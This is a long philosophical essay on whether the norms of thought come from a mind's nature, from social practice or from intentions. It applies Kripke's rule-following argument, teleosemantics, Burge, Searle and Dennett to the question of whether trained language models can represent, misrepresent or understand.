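# Whether the norms of thought are built into a mind or learned from others, and whether trained systems understand

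## What a norm of thought is, and why it matters for trained systems

A norm of thought is a standard by which a judgment, an inference or a use of a word is correct or incorrect, regardless of what actually happens. A person can fall short of such a standard by judging that a white wall is red, drawing a conclusion that the evidence does not support, or saying "arcane" where the word should be "ancient". Philosophers disagree about where these standards come from. Some hold that they belong to a mind's own nature. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) and Robert Brandom place them in social practice, in the ways people correct one another and ask one another for reasons. The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) traced them to the intentions of the individual thinker.

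The disagreement matters in practice because of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models with feedback until they respond much as people do. If such training is enough to bring a model under the norms of thought, the model can be mistaken in the same sense as a person. If more is needed, the model may be wrong only by the standards of the people who use it, as a stopped clock is.

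### Five ways to produce "That's red"

A simple sensor, a parrot, a two-year-old, an adult and a chatbot with a camera all face a ripe tomato. The sensor plays a recording of "That's red" whenever enough long-wavelength light reaches it. The parrot says the words because its owner used to give it a nut for saying them near red things. The child and the adult also say them, and the chatbot prints them. If a white card with a hidden red lamp shining on it replaces the tomato, all five produce "That's red" again, but now the sentence is false. Which of them has made a mistake, and by what standard?

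Brandom often introduces his account of mind and language with a smaller version of this puzzle, which Wanderer quotes in *Parrots*. The smaller puzzle is how a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things differs from a human reporter who makes the same noise in the same circumstances.

The sensor has failed if a greengrocer bought it to sort tomatoes, but it has worked perfectly if a photographer bought it to warn of red light. Nothing in its wiring favours one description over the other. The parrot has wants of its own and may go without its nut, but missing a nut is not obviously the same as judging falsely. In an essay on Sellars's theory of observation, Brandom groups parrots with sensors because both have reliable dispositions to respond differently to different things. For Sellars's purposes, the parrot's sentience makes no essential cognitive difference. On this reading,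 human observers differ from both because they have sapience, the capacity to judge and to know.

When the adult is told about the lamp, she can take back her remark and say that the card only looked red. She also knows that a red thing is coloured and is not green all over. The child can do a little of this and is learning the rest. The chatbot does it too, often with an apology. But training shaped both its original remark and its retraction, so the retraction alone does not settle whether the chatbot has recognised an error or has only produced the words that usually follow a correction.

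### Regularities and norms

A regularity is a pattern in what something does or is disposed to do, described without saying what it ought to do. Suppose a parrot squawks at red things nineteen times in twenty. Under this description, the one time it doesn't squawk lowers the percentage but isn't a mistake.

A norm still holds when people break it. Suppose every clerk in an office adds 68 and 57 and gets 115, because they all forget to carry the one. Their answers are perfectly regular, but wrong. An auditor who finds 115 in the ledger blames the clerk rather than the rule of addition, whereas astronomers who find a planet off its predicted course blame the prediction.

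*Machines of Meaning* (2024), a paper on formal accounts of language, argues that rules are models of consistencies people observe in behaviour, not the source of that behaviour. This account fits the planet but fits the clerks poorly, since the rule that best models what they do yields the wrong answer, 115. The paper also emphasises interaction between speakers, which brings their separate models of language closer together. But convergence alone does not make an answer right, since clerks who all write 115 have already converged.

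### Being correct and being what one ought to think

"That's red" is correct, in the sense of true, if the thing is red. What a person ought to think also depends on other matters, above all the evidence. The adult who had no reason to suspect a hidden lamp judged as she should have, even though her judgment was false. Someone who believes on a hunch that the next playing card will be red may turn out to be right, but still should not have believed it.

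There is a harder issue underneath. Does truth carry an "ought" of its own, before anyone brings in evidence, honesty or usefulness? An influential argument says that it does. The entry *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "the simple argument" and finds its classic defence in a 1989 paper by Paul Boghossian. With "red" in place of Boghossian's "green", it runs:

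- If "red" means red for a speaker, it is correct for the speaker to apply "red" to a thing if and only if the thing is red.
- Therefore, if "red" means red for a speaker, the speaker ought to apply "red" to a thing if and only if the thing is red.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise. The conclusion, that a speaker ought to apply "red" to all red things and to nothing else, faces a problem whether or not it follows. There are far too many red things for anyone to call each of them red, and it is odd to say that people ought to do what they cannot. Some defenders therefore replace "ought" with "may", so that a speaker may apply the word to red things and only to them.

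The more damaging objection concerns the word "correct", which can express a demand but can also merely classify applications of a term as true or false. *Semantic Normativity* (Wikforss 2001) gives the example of a speaker who misperceives a cow and says "That's a horse". Her statement is false, but she believed the animal was a horse and chose the word that expresses this belief, so it is hard to name a rule of meaning that she broke. One could reply that a person who wishes to speak the truth ought to call only horses "horse". Wikforss answers that the weather also helps determine whether someone ought to take a coat, and nobody concludes from this that the weather is normative.

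Defenders of the simple argument insist that correctness is entirely normative, and that a speaker who misapplies a word violates an obligation even when nobody minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, however, that this normative notion of correctness and a plain distinction between true and false classify applications of a word in the same way. If the plain distinction is enough, those who find a norm in truth alone have to explain why a theory of meaning needs the additional "ought", which the simple argument does not do.

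We can call all five outputs for the white card false, taken as sentences of English, without assuming much. Saying that the sensor or the chatbot did something it ought not to have done is a much larger claim.

### Plus and quus

If content does come with a standard, something must still determine which standard it is. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument, drawn from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the obvious candidate, the speaker's past use of the word, cannot do this.

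Imagine a person who has done many sums but has never dealt with a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 keeps the arithmetic short.) Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant a different function, *quus*, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes out in this way:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

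| Numbers | Result by plus | Result by quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum she has done belongs with the upper rows. If she meant quus, the answer consistent with her past usage is 5. Quus is one of infinitely many functions that fit her record exactly. Let *N* be the largest number in that record. For any number *k* greater than *N*, there is a function that matches addition when both numbers are below *k* and gives 5 otherwise.

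The sceptic challenges the speaker to say which fact about her mind or behaviour made her word "plus" stand for addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and even grants her a perfect memory and full access to every such fact.

She might reply that she learned a general instruction, such as to put two heaps together and count them, and not a list of examples. But she has only ever counted finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as easily as "plus". She might also say that addition is the simpler hypothesis. Simplicity gives her a reason to choose between hypotheses, but the sceptic is asking what fact those hypotheses are about.

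A more promising reply appeals to dispositions. She would have said 125 all along if anyone had asked. The entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Kripke's objections. First, some numbers are too large for anyone to have a disposition to add them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Second, a disposition concerns what a speaker would say, whereas the meaning of "plus" seems to bear on what she should say. The forgetful clerks raise a further difficulty, because they are disposed to answer 115. If their dispositions fix what they mean, 115 is the right answer to the question as they understand it, and they have made no error.

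Wikforss thinks this last difficulty is less serious than it looks. A fragile glass may survive a fall because something interfered, but it was still fragile. Similarly, a speaker can be disposed to apply "horse" to horses and still sometimes apply it to a cow. A theory that derives meaning from use has to imply that any difference in meaning brings some difference in use, but it doesn't have to imply that every odd use brings a new meaning, and only that second claim would make error impossible. She is right about the logic, but the theory still needs a principle that leads from a speaker's dispositions, slips included, to one particular meaning. The sceptic can ask what makes that principle the right one, when another would lead from the same dispositions to quus.

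Kripke's sceptic concludes that there are no facts about meaning. Kripke called that conclusion "insane and intolerable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he endorsed neither the sceptic's argument nor the solution he worked out on Wittgenstein's behalf. However that debate ends, it is a mathematical fact that a finite record of behaviour fits many rules, so the record alone does not fix which one the speaker was following. Whatever does fix the rule must lie outside that record, and theories of norms differ about where.

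### Lanterns, coins and borrowed meaning

On the night of 18 April 1775, two lanterns hung in the steeple of Boston's Old North Church. Paul Revere had arranged the signal with Robert Newman, the sexton, so that colonists across the river in Charlestown would know how the British troops were leaving the city. One lantern meant by land, and two meant by sea. The signal was about the army's route, but nothing in the physical lanterns connected two lights with boats. If the men had agreed on the opposite code, the same two lanterns would have meant that the troops were marching by land. And if Newman had hung only one by accident, the signal would have been false by the standard that the agreement set.

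Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*. The word has little to do with intending to act: Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, warns that an intention is just one more mental state that is about something, as beliefs are. The lanterns have *derivative* intentionality, which means that they are about something only because people take them that way. Speaks adds the lines on a map and the needle of a fuel gauge. Not all aboutness can be of this borrowed kind, or so it seems, because the men who agreed on the code already had thoughts about the army, and those thoughts needed no code book. *Original* intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on an outside interpreter. (Brandom has his own use for "derivative", which draws the line around a speaking community and not around a single mind.)

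Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, show that errors, too, can be borrowed from people's purposes. Their example is an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, and when a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, people say that it has made a mistake. Suppose the machine is then shipped to Panama, where its new owners want it to accept quarter-balboas, which it cannot tell from American quarters. The device works exactly as before, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake and accepting a quarter-balboa is correct. The device was a detector of quarters only because of the purposes of its designers, owners and users. Likewise, what counts as an error for the "That's red" sensor depends on whether the greengrocer or the photographer is using it.

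In the same 1987 article, Dennett and Haugeland discuss a computer loaded with an encyclopedia and an elaborate system for answering questions from it. Naive users might think they were communicating with another person, but the system would still be a tool, and its aboutness a by-product of their use of it. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". They regard as most promising the approaches that deny that human thoughts have a special, original intentionality which artefacts lack. Anyone who wants to place the chatbot beside the lanterns therefore has to say what the adult has that the chatbot lacks, beyond the fact that engineers built the chatbot. The chatbot's printed words are about tomatoes in the borrowed way, since English speakers read them so, but it is disputed whether anything in the system is about the tomato without those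 readers.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, and in many current systems images too, and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set through training. They use three kinds of training, each with its own measure of success.

In *next-word prediction*, the model receives the start of a passage, and the training program checks how much probability it gave to the word that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next word was "red" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. The target is always the word somebody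 wrote, even if the text is false, so if a caption calls a white card red, the model gets a low penalty for predicting "red".

In *preference training*, the model produces two answers to a request, and a person, or another model with written instructions, picks the better one. In the most common version, developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers judges will like, then adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Judges often favour accuracy, but a judge who wrongly takes the card in a photograph to be red will prefer the false answer that it is red.

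*Training on checkable rewards* replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where the program can compare an answer with the correct one, such as 125, or run the code. It can also work for colours if someone has already labelled the pictures.

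So in every case people outside the model chose a target, and training produces a regularity that approaches it. The quus argument applies to this process almost unchanged, because a model, like the person in Kripke's story, has met only finitely many examples. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the argument to models and concludes that equating meaning with use can explain why a model behaves correctly on cases close to its training data, but does not justify the claim that an expression keeps the same meaning over an unlimited range of new cases. The point is sound, but it gives no reason to rank the adult above the chatbot, because her record of sums is finite too. Anyone who thinks she follows the rule for addition while the chatbot only imitates people who follow it must find the difference in something other than the number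 of examples.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When people say that a chatbot "just predicts words" and so cannot really mean anything, they are usually answering several questions at once. It helps to ask them separately.

- **Does having content bring norms with it?** If a state is about the card's colour, is there already something that the thinker ought to do or avoid, or is there only the fact that the state is true or false?
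- **Where do the norms come from?** They might follow from content that a state has on other grounds, or they might come first and give the state its content. In either case something must put them in force.
- **Does understanding require norms?** Perhaps a system could grasp what "red" means without being answerable to any standard. Or perhaps being answerable is part of what grasping a meaning is.

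Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a philosopher could hold that every norm is a social product, as table manners are, and also that a mind can represent the colour of a card without any norm.

On the *built-in view*, a mind has content and norms together, and both belong to its own nature, meaning its capacities or biological functions. Understanding then requires norms but not other people, so a castaway who grew up alone could misjudge the card and be wrong by a standard of her own. Whether the chatbot could be wrong in the same way depends in particular on whether training can give a system the right kind of capacities or functions.

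The *social-practice view* agrees that there is no content without norms but disagrees about where norms come from. People create norms by holding one another to them, and a noise or an inner state gets its content from its place in that activity. Sellars therefore explained thought in terms of language, reversing the order many philosophers have followed. Understanding "red" means being a participant who can give reasons for calling something red and who accepts what follows from doing so. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Brandom's version of the view to language models and distinguishes contributing to the circulation of messages from taking part in the exchange of reasons. The chatbot plainly contributes to the circulation of messages when it says "That's red." A sceptic must show that its retractions and its answers to "How do you know?" don't amount to taking part in the exchange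 of reasons.

Dretske's *intention-based view* differs from both in that it does not treat content as normative at all. On this view, a belief can be false without anyone violating a norm, and norms arise only from a thinker's purposes. A system could therefore misrepresent the card as red without being subject to any norm. So whether the chatbot's states are about the card is a separate question from whether it has purposes that a false belief would frustrate.

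## The view that norms come with the mind itself

Defenders of the built-in view agree that a creature can get something wrong even if nobody has ever corrected it, but they disagree about why. Some derive the standard of error from natural selection, and others from the nature of perception, from what it is to have a mental capacity, or from the biology of the brain. What they should think of language models depends heavily on which of these sources they choose.

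### A frog, a fly and a pellet

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, the frog flicks out its tongue and swallows it. If an experimenter tosses a lead pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. Much the same happens inside the frog both times: a small dark shape moves across the retina, certain nerve cells fire, and the tongue shoots out. Yet we naturally call the second snap a mistake. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained how it can be a mistake without appealing to anyone's opinion of the frog.

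Their explanation starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whereas the noise made no difference. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's *proper function*, the thing it is for. This account is called the selected-effects theory, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes it as the dominant view of functions.

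The same account applies to the frog. Ancestral frogs differed in their wiring, and some shot out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. Most such things around a pond were flies, so these frogs ate better and left more offspring, who inherited the wiring. Frogs have the wiring today because it put flies into their ancestors' stomachs, and that is what it is for. When a frog swallows a pellet instead, the wiring works as it always has but fails to serve that purpose.

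A function in this sense is a norm rather than a regularity. Millikan's favourite example is sperm, which are for fertilising eggs even though hardly any of them ever do. The frog's standard of error depends only on its ancestry, so it doesn't require other frogs around it.

Millikan also uses ancestry to answer Kripke's sceptic, in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female further along her path by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. His ancestors encountered only finitely many speeds, so their record also fits a deviant rule on which a male turns in the usual way except at one speed that none of them encountered, when he stays put. Millikan answers that his ancestors left descendants because they turned in a way that led them to females. The exception contributed to no mating, so it is not part of what the mechanism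 is for.

This answer is better than saying that the usual rule is simpler, because it appeals to a fact about the past, namely what led to the matings, and not to a preference among hypotheses. But it is less clear how the answer extends to "plus", since nobody's ancestors left more children by adding large numbers correctly. Millikan therefore has to derive the function of a learned skill from the functions of the mechanisms that learned it, and the sceptic can ask again why those mechanisms are for learning plus and not quus.

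### Fly, food or small dark thing

The frog itself raises a similar problem. The things its ancestors caught were flies, but they were also food and small dark moving things. Which snaps count as mistakes depends on which description gives the content of the frog's inner state.

| If the frog's state means | Fly | Edible grub on a moving string | Lead pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | correct | mistake | mistake |
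| Food | correct | correct | mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | correct | correct | correct |

In the bottom row, snapping at the pellet is not a mistake. The theory is attractive largely because it explains error, yet it does not seem to determine whether the frog has made one. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection hard.

One answer depends on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between the things that are selected and the property they are selected for. He illustrated it with a child's toy that has layers with holes of different sizes, so that only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. In the same way, natural selection favoured frogs that caught dark things because those things were food, not because they were dark. Millikan's theory also implies that the frog's signal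 is about food, because food must be present for the parts of the frog that use the signal, its tongue and stomach, to do their job.

Neander looked instead at the cells that produce the signal. Their function is to respond to something, and they can respond to size and motion but not to nutritional value. So she concluded that the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, which is roughly how neuroscientists describe it too. On her view, a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. The frog can still misperceive, for example when damaged cells fire when nothing is there.

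Both answers are definite, but they differ, and it is hard to see what further fact about frogs would decide between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries as misguided if theories of content are meant to be scientific explanations. That seems fair for frogs, because biologists can explain the snapping on either reading. The worry is harder to dismiss for artificial systems. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the case of a network with a state that usually responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in poor light. Anyone who relies on the network would want to know whether the state represents dogs, so that the network has made an error, or represents both dogs and badly lit horses.

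### Standards that nobody follows

Even if selection fixes a definite function, that function may not be a norm. Wikforss and Kathrin Glüer have argued that any norm belonging to content itself would have to guide the thinker. But to follow a norm, a thinker needs intentions and beliefs, which already have content. If that content also depends on following norms, the explanation leads to an infinite regress.

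*Norms of Intentionality* rejects the assumption about guidance with an example. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, and José, a city planner, draws a plan for the city's future. By coincidence, the two sheets are identical, molecule for molecule. Both differ from the present city in a few places. Joe's map is wrong there, but José's plan isn't, because those are the places he proposes to change. The two sheets are therefore subject to different standards, even though neither is following a rule.

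If beliefs resemble maps in this respect, the regress disappears. It is also no longer a problem for the simple argument that nobody can call every red thing red. "Ought" implies "can" for people who are deciding what to do, but an old map ought to match the city even though the map can't do anything about it.

Joe's sheet is a map because Joe meant it to be one, so the example doesn't show that beliefs get their standards without help. For frogs, selection has to do what Joe's intention does for the map, though the paper also argues that its theory does not depend on natural selection in particular. A critic like Wikforss may still say that "malfunction" merely sorts snaps into those that do what earlier snaps did to help frogs survive and those that don't. Neander's own term, "descriptive normativity", is suitably modest. A proper function sets a standard that holds whatever actually happens,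 and a performance can fail to meet it. That is enough for a norm as defined here, though it gives the frog no reason to do better.

### Accuracy as the function of perception

The American philosopher Tyler Burge agrees that norms come with the mind but thinks that natural selection is not their source. A rabbit that bolts from every passing shadow will sometimes escape a hawk, so its alarm system is good for survival even though nearly all the alarms are false. Usefulness is therefore a different kind of success from accuracy. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that perception has its own function, which is to represent things accurately, and that no account of biological usefulness can replace it.

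A white page in the shade can send less light to the eye than a black page in the sun, yet it still looks white, because the visual system separates the colour of a surface from the light that falls on it. Psychologists call this a constancy. Burge holds that constancies distinguish perception from other responses to the world, and he finds them in bees and jumping spiders as well as people. A bacterium that swims towards the light has no constancies, so on his view it registers the light without perceiving anything.

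Norms follow from the function. A perception ought to be accurate, and a perceptual system ought to do as well as it can with the light it receives. The adult who sees a white card as red under a hidden red lamp fails the first norm but meets the second, because her eyes and brain did as well as they could with misleading light. Both norms also apply to the jumping spider, although it can't think about either.

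Burge takes this function from the science of vision rather than deriving it from anything more basic. That science explains how a system gets from patterns of light to accurate representations of surfaces, and why it sometimes fails. This gives his view firm support for animals that scientists have studied, but it does not explain how a physical thing comes to represent anything in the first place. It also leaves room for the objection to the simple argument, since vision science could perhaps describe representations as "accurate" or "inaccurate" without ever using "ought".

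### Mistakes as imperfect exercises

In *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, Frost (2012) asks why minds can make mistakes when atoms and pistons can't. His answer begins with the idea of a capacity. On most theories, a capacity can only be exercised successfully. For example, a fragile glass that survives a fall has not exercised its fragility at all, even imperfectly.

Frost argues that some capacities are *fallible*, meaning that they can be exercised perfectly or imperfectly, and that an imperfect exercise rules out a perfect one on that occasion. Someone who believes that 68 + 57 is 115 has exercised her capacity to know, but in a way that stops her from knowing the sum. The norm is part of the capacity and doesn't have to be added from outside, because the capacity is a capacity to know and a false belief is an imperfect exercise of it.

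The same goes for action, which is a different capacity from knowing and so has different ways of going wrong. Frost discusses a story by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record.

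Frost's main opponents accept that people can know things and can be mistaken, but they hope to explain this with simpler capacities, like those of glass. The "That's red" sensor has such a capacity, and it exercises it perfectly well when shown the white card under the red lamp. To explain knowers in terms of such capacities, these opponents would have to explain why knowledge and mere belief have a common source, and why that source is directed at knowledge. Frost argues that no such reduction can succeed.

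He is right that a bare list of dispositions leaves something out. The auditor who finds 115 in the ledger thinks the clerk added badly, not that he performed some other operation perfectly. But the theory explains what an error is only once we know which capacity a person has. Kripke's sceptic can grant that the woman in his story has a fallible capacity and still ask why it is a capacity to add. If it were a capacity to compute quus, 5 would be the correct answer and 125 would be a mistake.

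### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that no program can give a computer a mind. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in slips with Chinese characters on them. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that his replies look like those of a native speaker. If a slip asks what colour a ripe tomato is, he returns the character for "red" without knowing that the slip was about a tomato, or even that it was a question.

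Searle in the room does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding. He later argued more abstractly that programs operate on symbols by their shape, that minds have contents, and that shape alone is not enough for content.

The best-known reply is the *systems reply*. According to this reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the rule book and the slips, just as a person can understand English although no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, out in a field. The man would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

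Defenders of the systems reply answer that the memorised program might support a second mind that shares the man's brain but not his beliefs. If someone asks him whether he understands Chinese, the answer will be no if the question is in English and yes if it is in Chinese. Searle trusts the English answer, but it applies only to the English speaker. So the thought experiment shows how odd it would be for the system to understand, without proving that it doesn't.

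A second reply puts the program in a robot with a camera. Searle responded that the camera would only send more symbols into the room.

Searle held that the brain produces aboutness biologically, as the stomach produces digestion, and that a computer simulation of digestion does not digest anything. He therefore called human intentionality *intrinsic*, where this report says original. On his view, the conditions under which a belief is true belong to the belief itself, so it can be wrong by its own standard. He allowed that an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers would have a mind, but denied that a program could give a machine those powers.

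Searle's view also conflicts with Millikan's. He held that hearts cause blood to flow, but that nothing in nature makes this their purpose. People assign hearts that purpose because they value survival. If so, the frog's standard of error comes from people, just as a drinks machine's does. Millikan can reply that some effects of hearts explain why hearts spread, and that this is a historical fact whatever anyone values. On this point she has the better argument. Searle never identified the powers of the brain that produce content or explained why they give a belief one content rather than another.

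### Dennett's coin machine

The example of the drinks machine that went to Panama comes from an essay by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who called the machine a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is American slang for a quarter. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett used the example to argue against those who think that human errors, unlike the machine's, do not depend on anyone else's purposes.

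Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and have your body frozen. To protect the capsule for 400 years, you build a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make plans you couldn't have foreseen. Searle would have to say that the robot's goals and beliefs are only derived from yours, however clever it becomes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the view that human bodies are survival machines for genes. If the robot's intentionality is derivative because its design serves your survival, ours should be derivative too.

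Dennett gave a version of the Panama example with frogs in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Zookeepers rescue a nearly extinct species of frog and feed the frogs by launching food pellets past them. The frogs thrive, and eventually none of them has ever seen a fly. Dennett held that no deeper fact settles exactly when their nerve cells stopped signaling flies and began signaling pellets, or what the signal meant to begin with. He argued that the same is true of our own thoughts.

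The obvious reply is that natural selection cannot be the source of anyone's meanings, because it contains no meanings to pass on. Two lanterns meant "by sea" because Revere and Newman had agreed that they would, but natural selection involves no such agreement. A creature can owe its thoughts to a process without depending on an interpreter. Millikan can therefore accept almost everything in Dennett's account and still call the frog's intentionality original, since no outside observer has to interpret the frog. Burge can instead say that genes explain why perceivers exist, but that accuracy is a standard of perception itself.

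These replies weaken the claim that all our intentionality is borrowed, but they don't justify dismissing the robot merely because it has a designer. If a process with no understanding could produce frogs and people with contentful states, then the fact that engineers set up a process doesn't prove that it can't produce systems with such states. Whether a given system has them depends on its history or its workings.

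### Functions from training

Training a language model resembles natural selection in that it strengthens some internal arrangements and weakens others because of their effects. Millikan's and Dretske's theories both allow learning to produce functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that the philosopher Nicholas Shea also counts functions that do not come from evolution alone. So training might give a model's states functions, and with them a standard of error.

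The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have worked out this argument in the most detail. Their journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (February 2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

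They argue that models that learn only from text can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A model gets its information second-hand too. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model still differs substantially from animals because it depends completely on people's words.

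The second condition is harder to meet. The immediate function of next-word prediction is to predict words, and a model can do that perfectly by repeating a false caption. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rest their main argument on preference training. Suppose the judges choose between answers only by which is more truthful. If an internal state helps the model answer correctly because it carries information about the colour of tomatoes, training will strengthen the state for that reason. The state acquires the function of carrying that information, so it can misrepresent. Even a model that often invents facts can have such states, just as an unhealthy heart still has the function of pumping blood.

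*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes the two stages of training. The first stage only makes probable continuations more likely, while preference training selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe the world than situations to describe, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal states encoded which squares were "mine", "yours" or "empty". When the researchers changed one of these states so that an opponent's piece counted as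 the player's own, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board.

The experiment shows that the model uses these states, which a correlation alone could not show. But in Othello, the list of moves determines the position. So, as with the frog and the fly, nothing in the training distinguishes a state whose function is to track the board from one whose function is to track a complicated pattern in the list.

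Even a successful argument would cover only some of the norms of thought. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Shea argues that treating a system as an agent would also require it to have coherent representations and some mechanism for keeping them coherent. A system's states could each have the function of tracking something without meeting this requirement. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves don't claim that models understand. They note that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them.

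### Truth, or what the judges believe

The British philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has objected that preference training is a relatively marginal procedure. Models were already impressive before it, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is irrelevant, since many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce remarkable output without any. They are right about this, but there is another reason for Grindrod's doubt. Most of the states that make a model good at language formed before preference training, and their argument covers only those that the training kept because they helped the model produce true statements.

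*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is a more serious challenge because it uses the same kind of theory and reaches a different result. It concludes that the states of a model trained only to predict the next word represent which words occur together, and that preference training then makes them represent what people believe rather than the world itself. This difference matters in the case of the judge who takes the white card to be red. The model that prints "That's red" has misrepresented the card if the function of its state is to track the card, but it has represented the judge's belief correctly if the function is to track what judges believe about the card.

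Sober's distinction between selecting a thing and selecting it for a property helps a little. When judges can check the facts, their approval depends on the truth, so the truth helps explain why the state survived; otherwise, only the judges' beliefs explain it. So the answer probably varies by subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede something like this when they limit their claim to areas where training emphasised factual accuracy.

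Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that every attempt to specify what connects a representation with the world produces another description, and that a description is not a connection. But a description of digestion can be a correct account of what stomachs do without digesting anything. If the argument worked against language models, it would also rule out any theory of how people's thoughts are about things.

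Another worry is that the function-based view applies to too many systems. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the Brains Blog post, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. A defender of the view could accept that such a controller represents temperature, say, in a minimal way. But then saying that a chatbot represents something is a much weaker claim than it seemed.

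Relying on history also has problems. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* lists several standard complaints, including that nobody knows the relevant history and that content fixed by history has no power to cause anything. Developers have records of how they trained a model, which helps with the first complaint, but the second is harder to avoid. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained only on next-word prediction that happens to end up with exactly the same parameters as a model that also had preference training. The two would give the same answers to every question. Yet on the historical view, the states that owed their content to preference training in one model would be about nothing in the other, and so could not misrepresent. Anyone who thinks a mistake should make some difference to how a system works will find this hard to accept. A being that came into existence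 by chance, with no history, raises the same difficulty for animals.

### Words that bring their functions with them

Grindrod's own proposal also comes from Millikan but concerns words instead of inner states. People keep using the word "red" because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, such as passing on true beliefs about colour. That gives the word a function, and each new use inherits the function by being a copy of earlier uses. An ant that happens to trace the letters "red" in the sand isn't copying earlier uses, so its marks don't inherit the function. Grindrod suggests that a language model reproduces the word partly because of what the word has been used to do, which helps explain where it occurs in the training text. On his view, the model's sentences can therefore be meaningful even if nothing inside it has content of its own.

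*Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) appeals to function in a different way, arguing that a model's output can be true or false because its designers intended it to give true answers to questions. In Millikan's terms, giving true answers is the model's proper function. Another version of the paper, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, calls the result "derivative reference" in its subtitle, which makes the model similar to the two-bitser.

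If either proposal is right, the chatbot prints a false sentence when it prints "That's red" about the white card, not just a string of letters that readers interpret as one. But the standard that makes the sentence false comes from the word or from the designers' purpose, and neither proposal implies that the chatbot has a judgment of its own that could be wrong.

### Cameras, capacities and programs

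On Burge's theory, the norms of perception do not apply to a model that receives only text, because it doesn't perceive. A chatbot with a camera is a more promising case if it has real constancies and can, for example, separate the colour of a card from the colour of the lamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, represents anything beyond that task, because its training rewarded nothing else. They think a text-only chatbot can have a better claim to do so. Applying Burge's theory therefore requires evidence about how a system processes light, while applying theirs requires evidence about what its training selected for.

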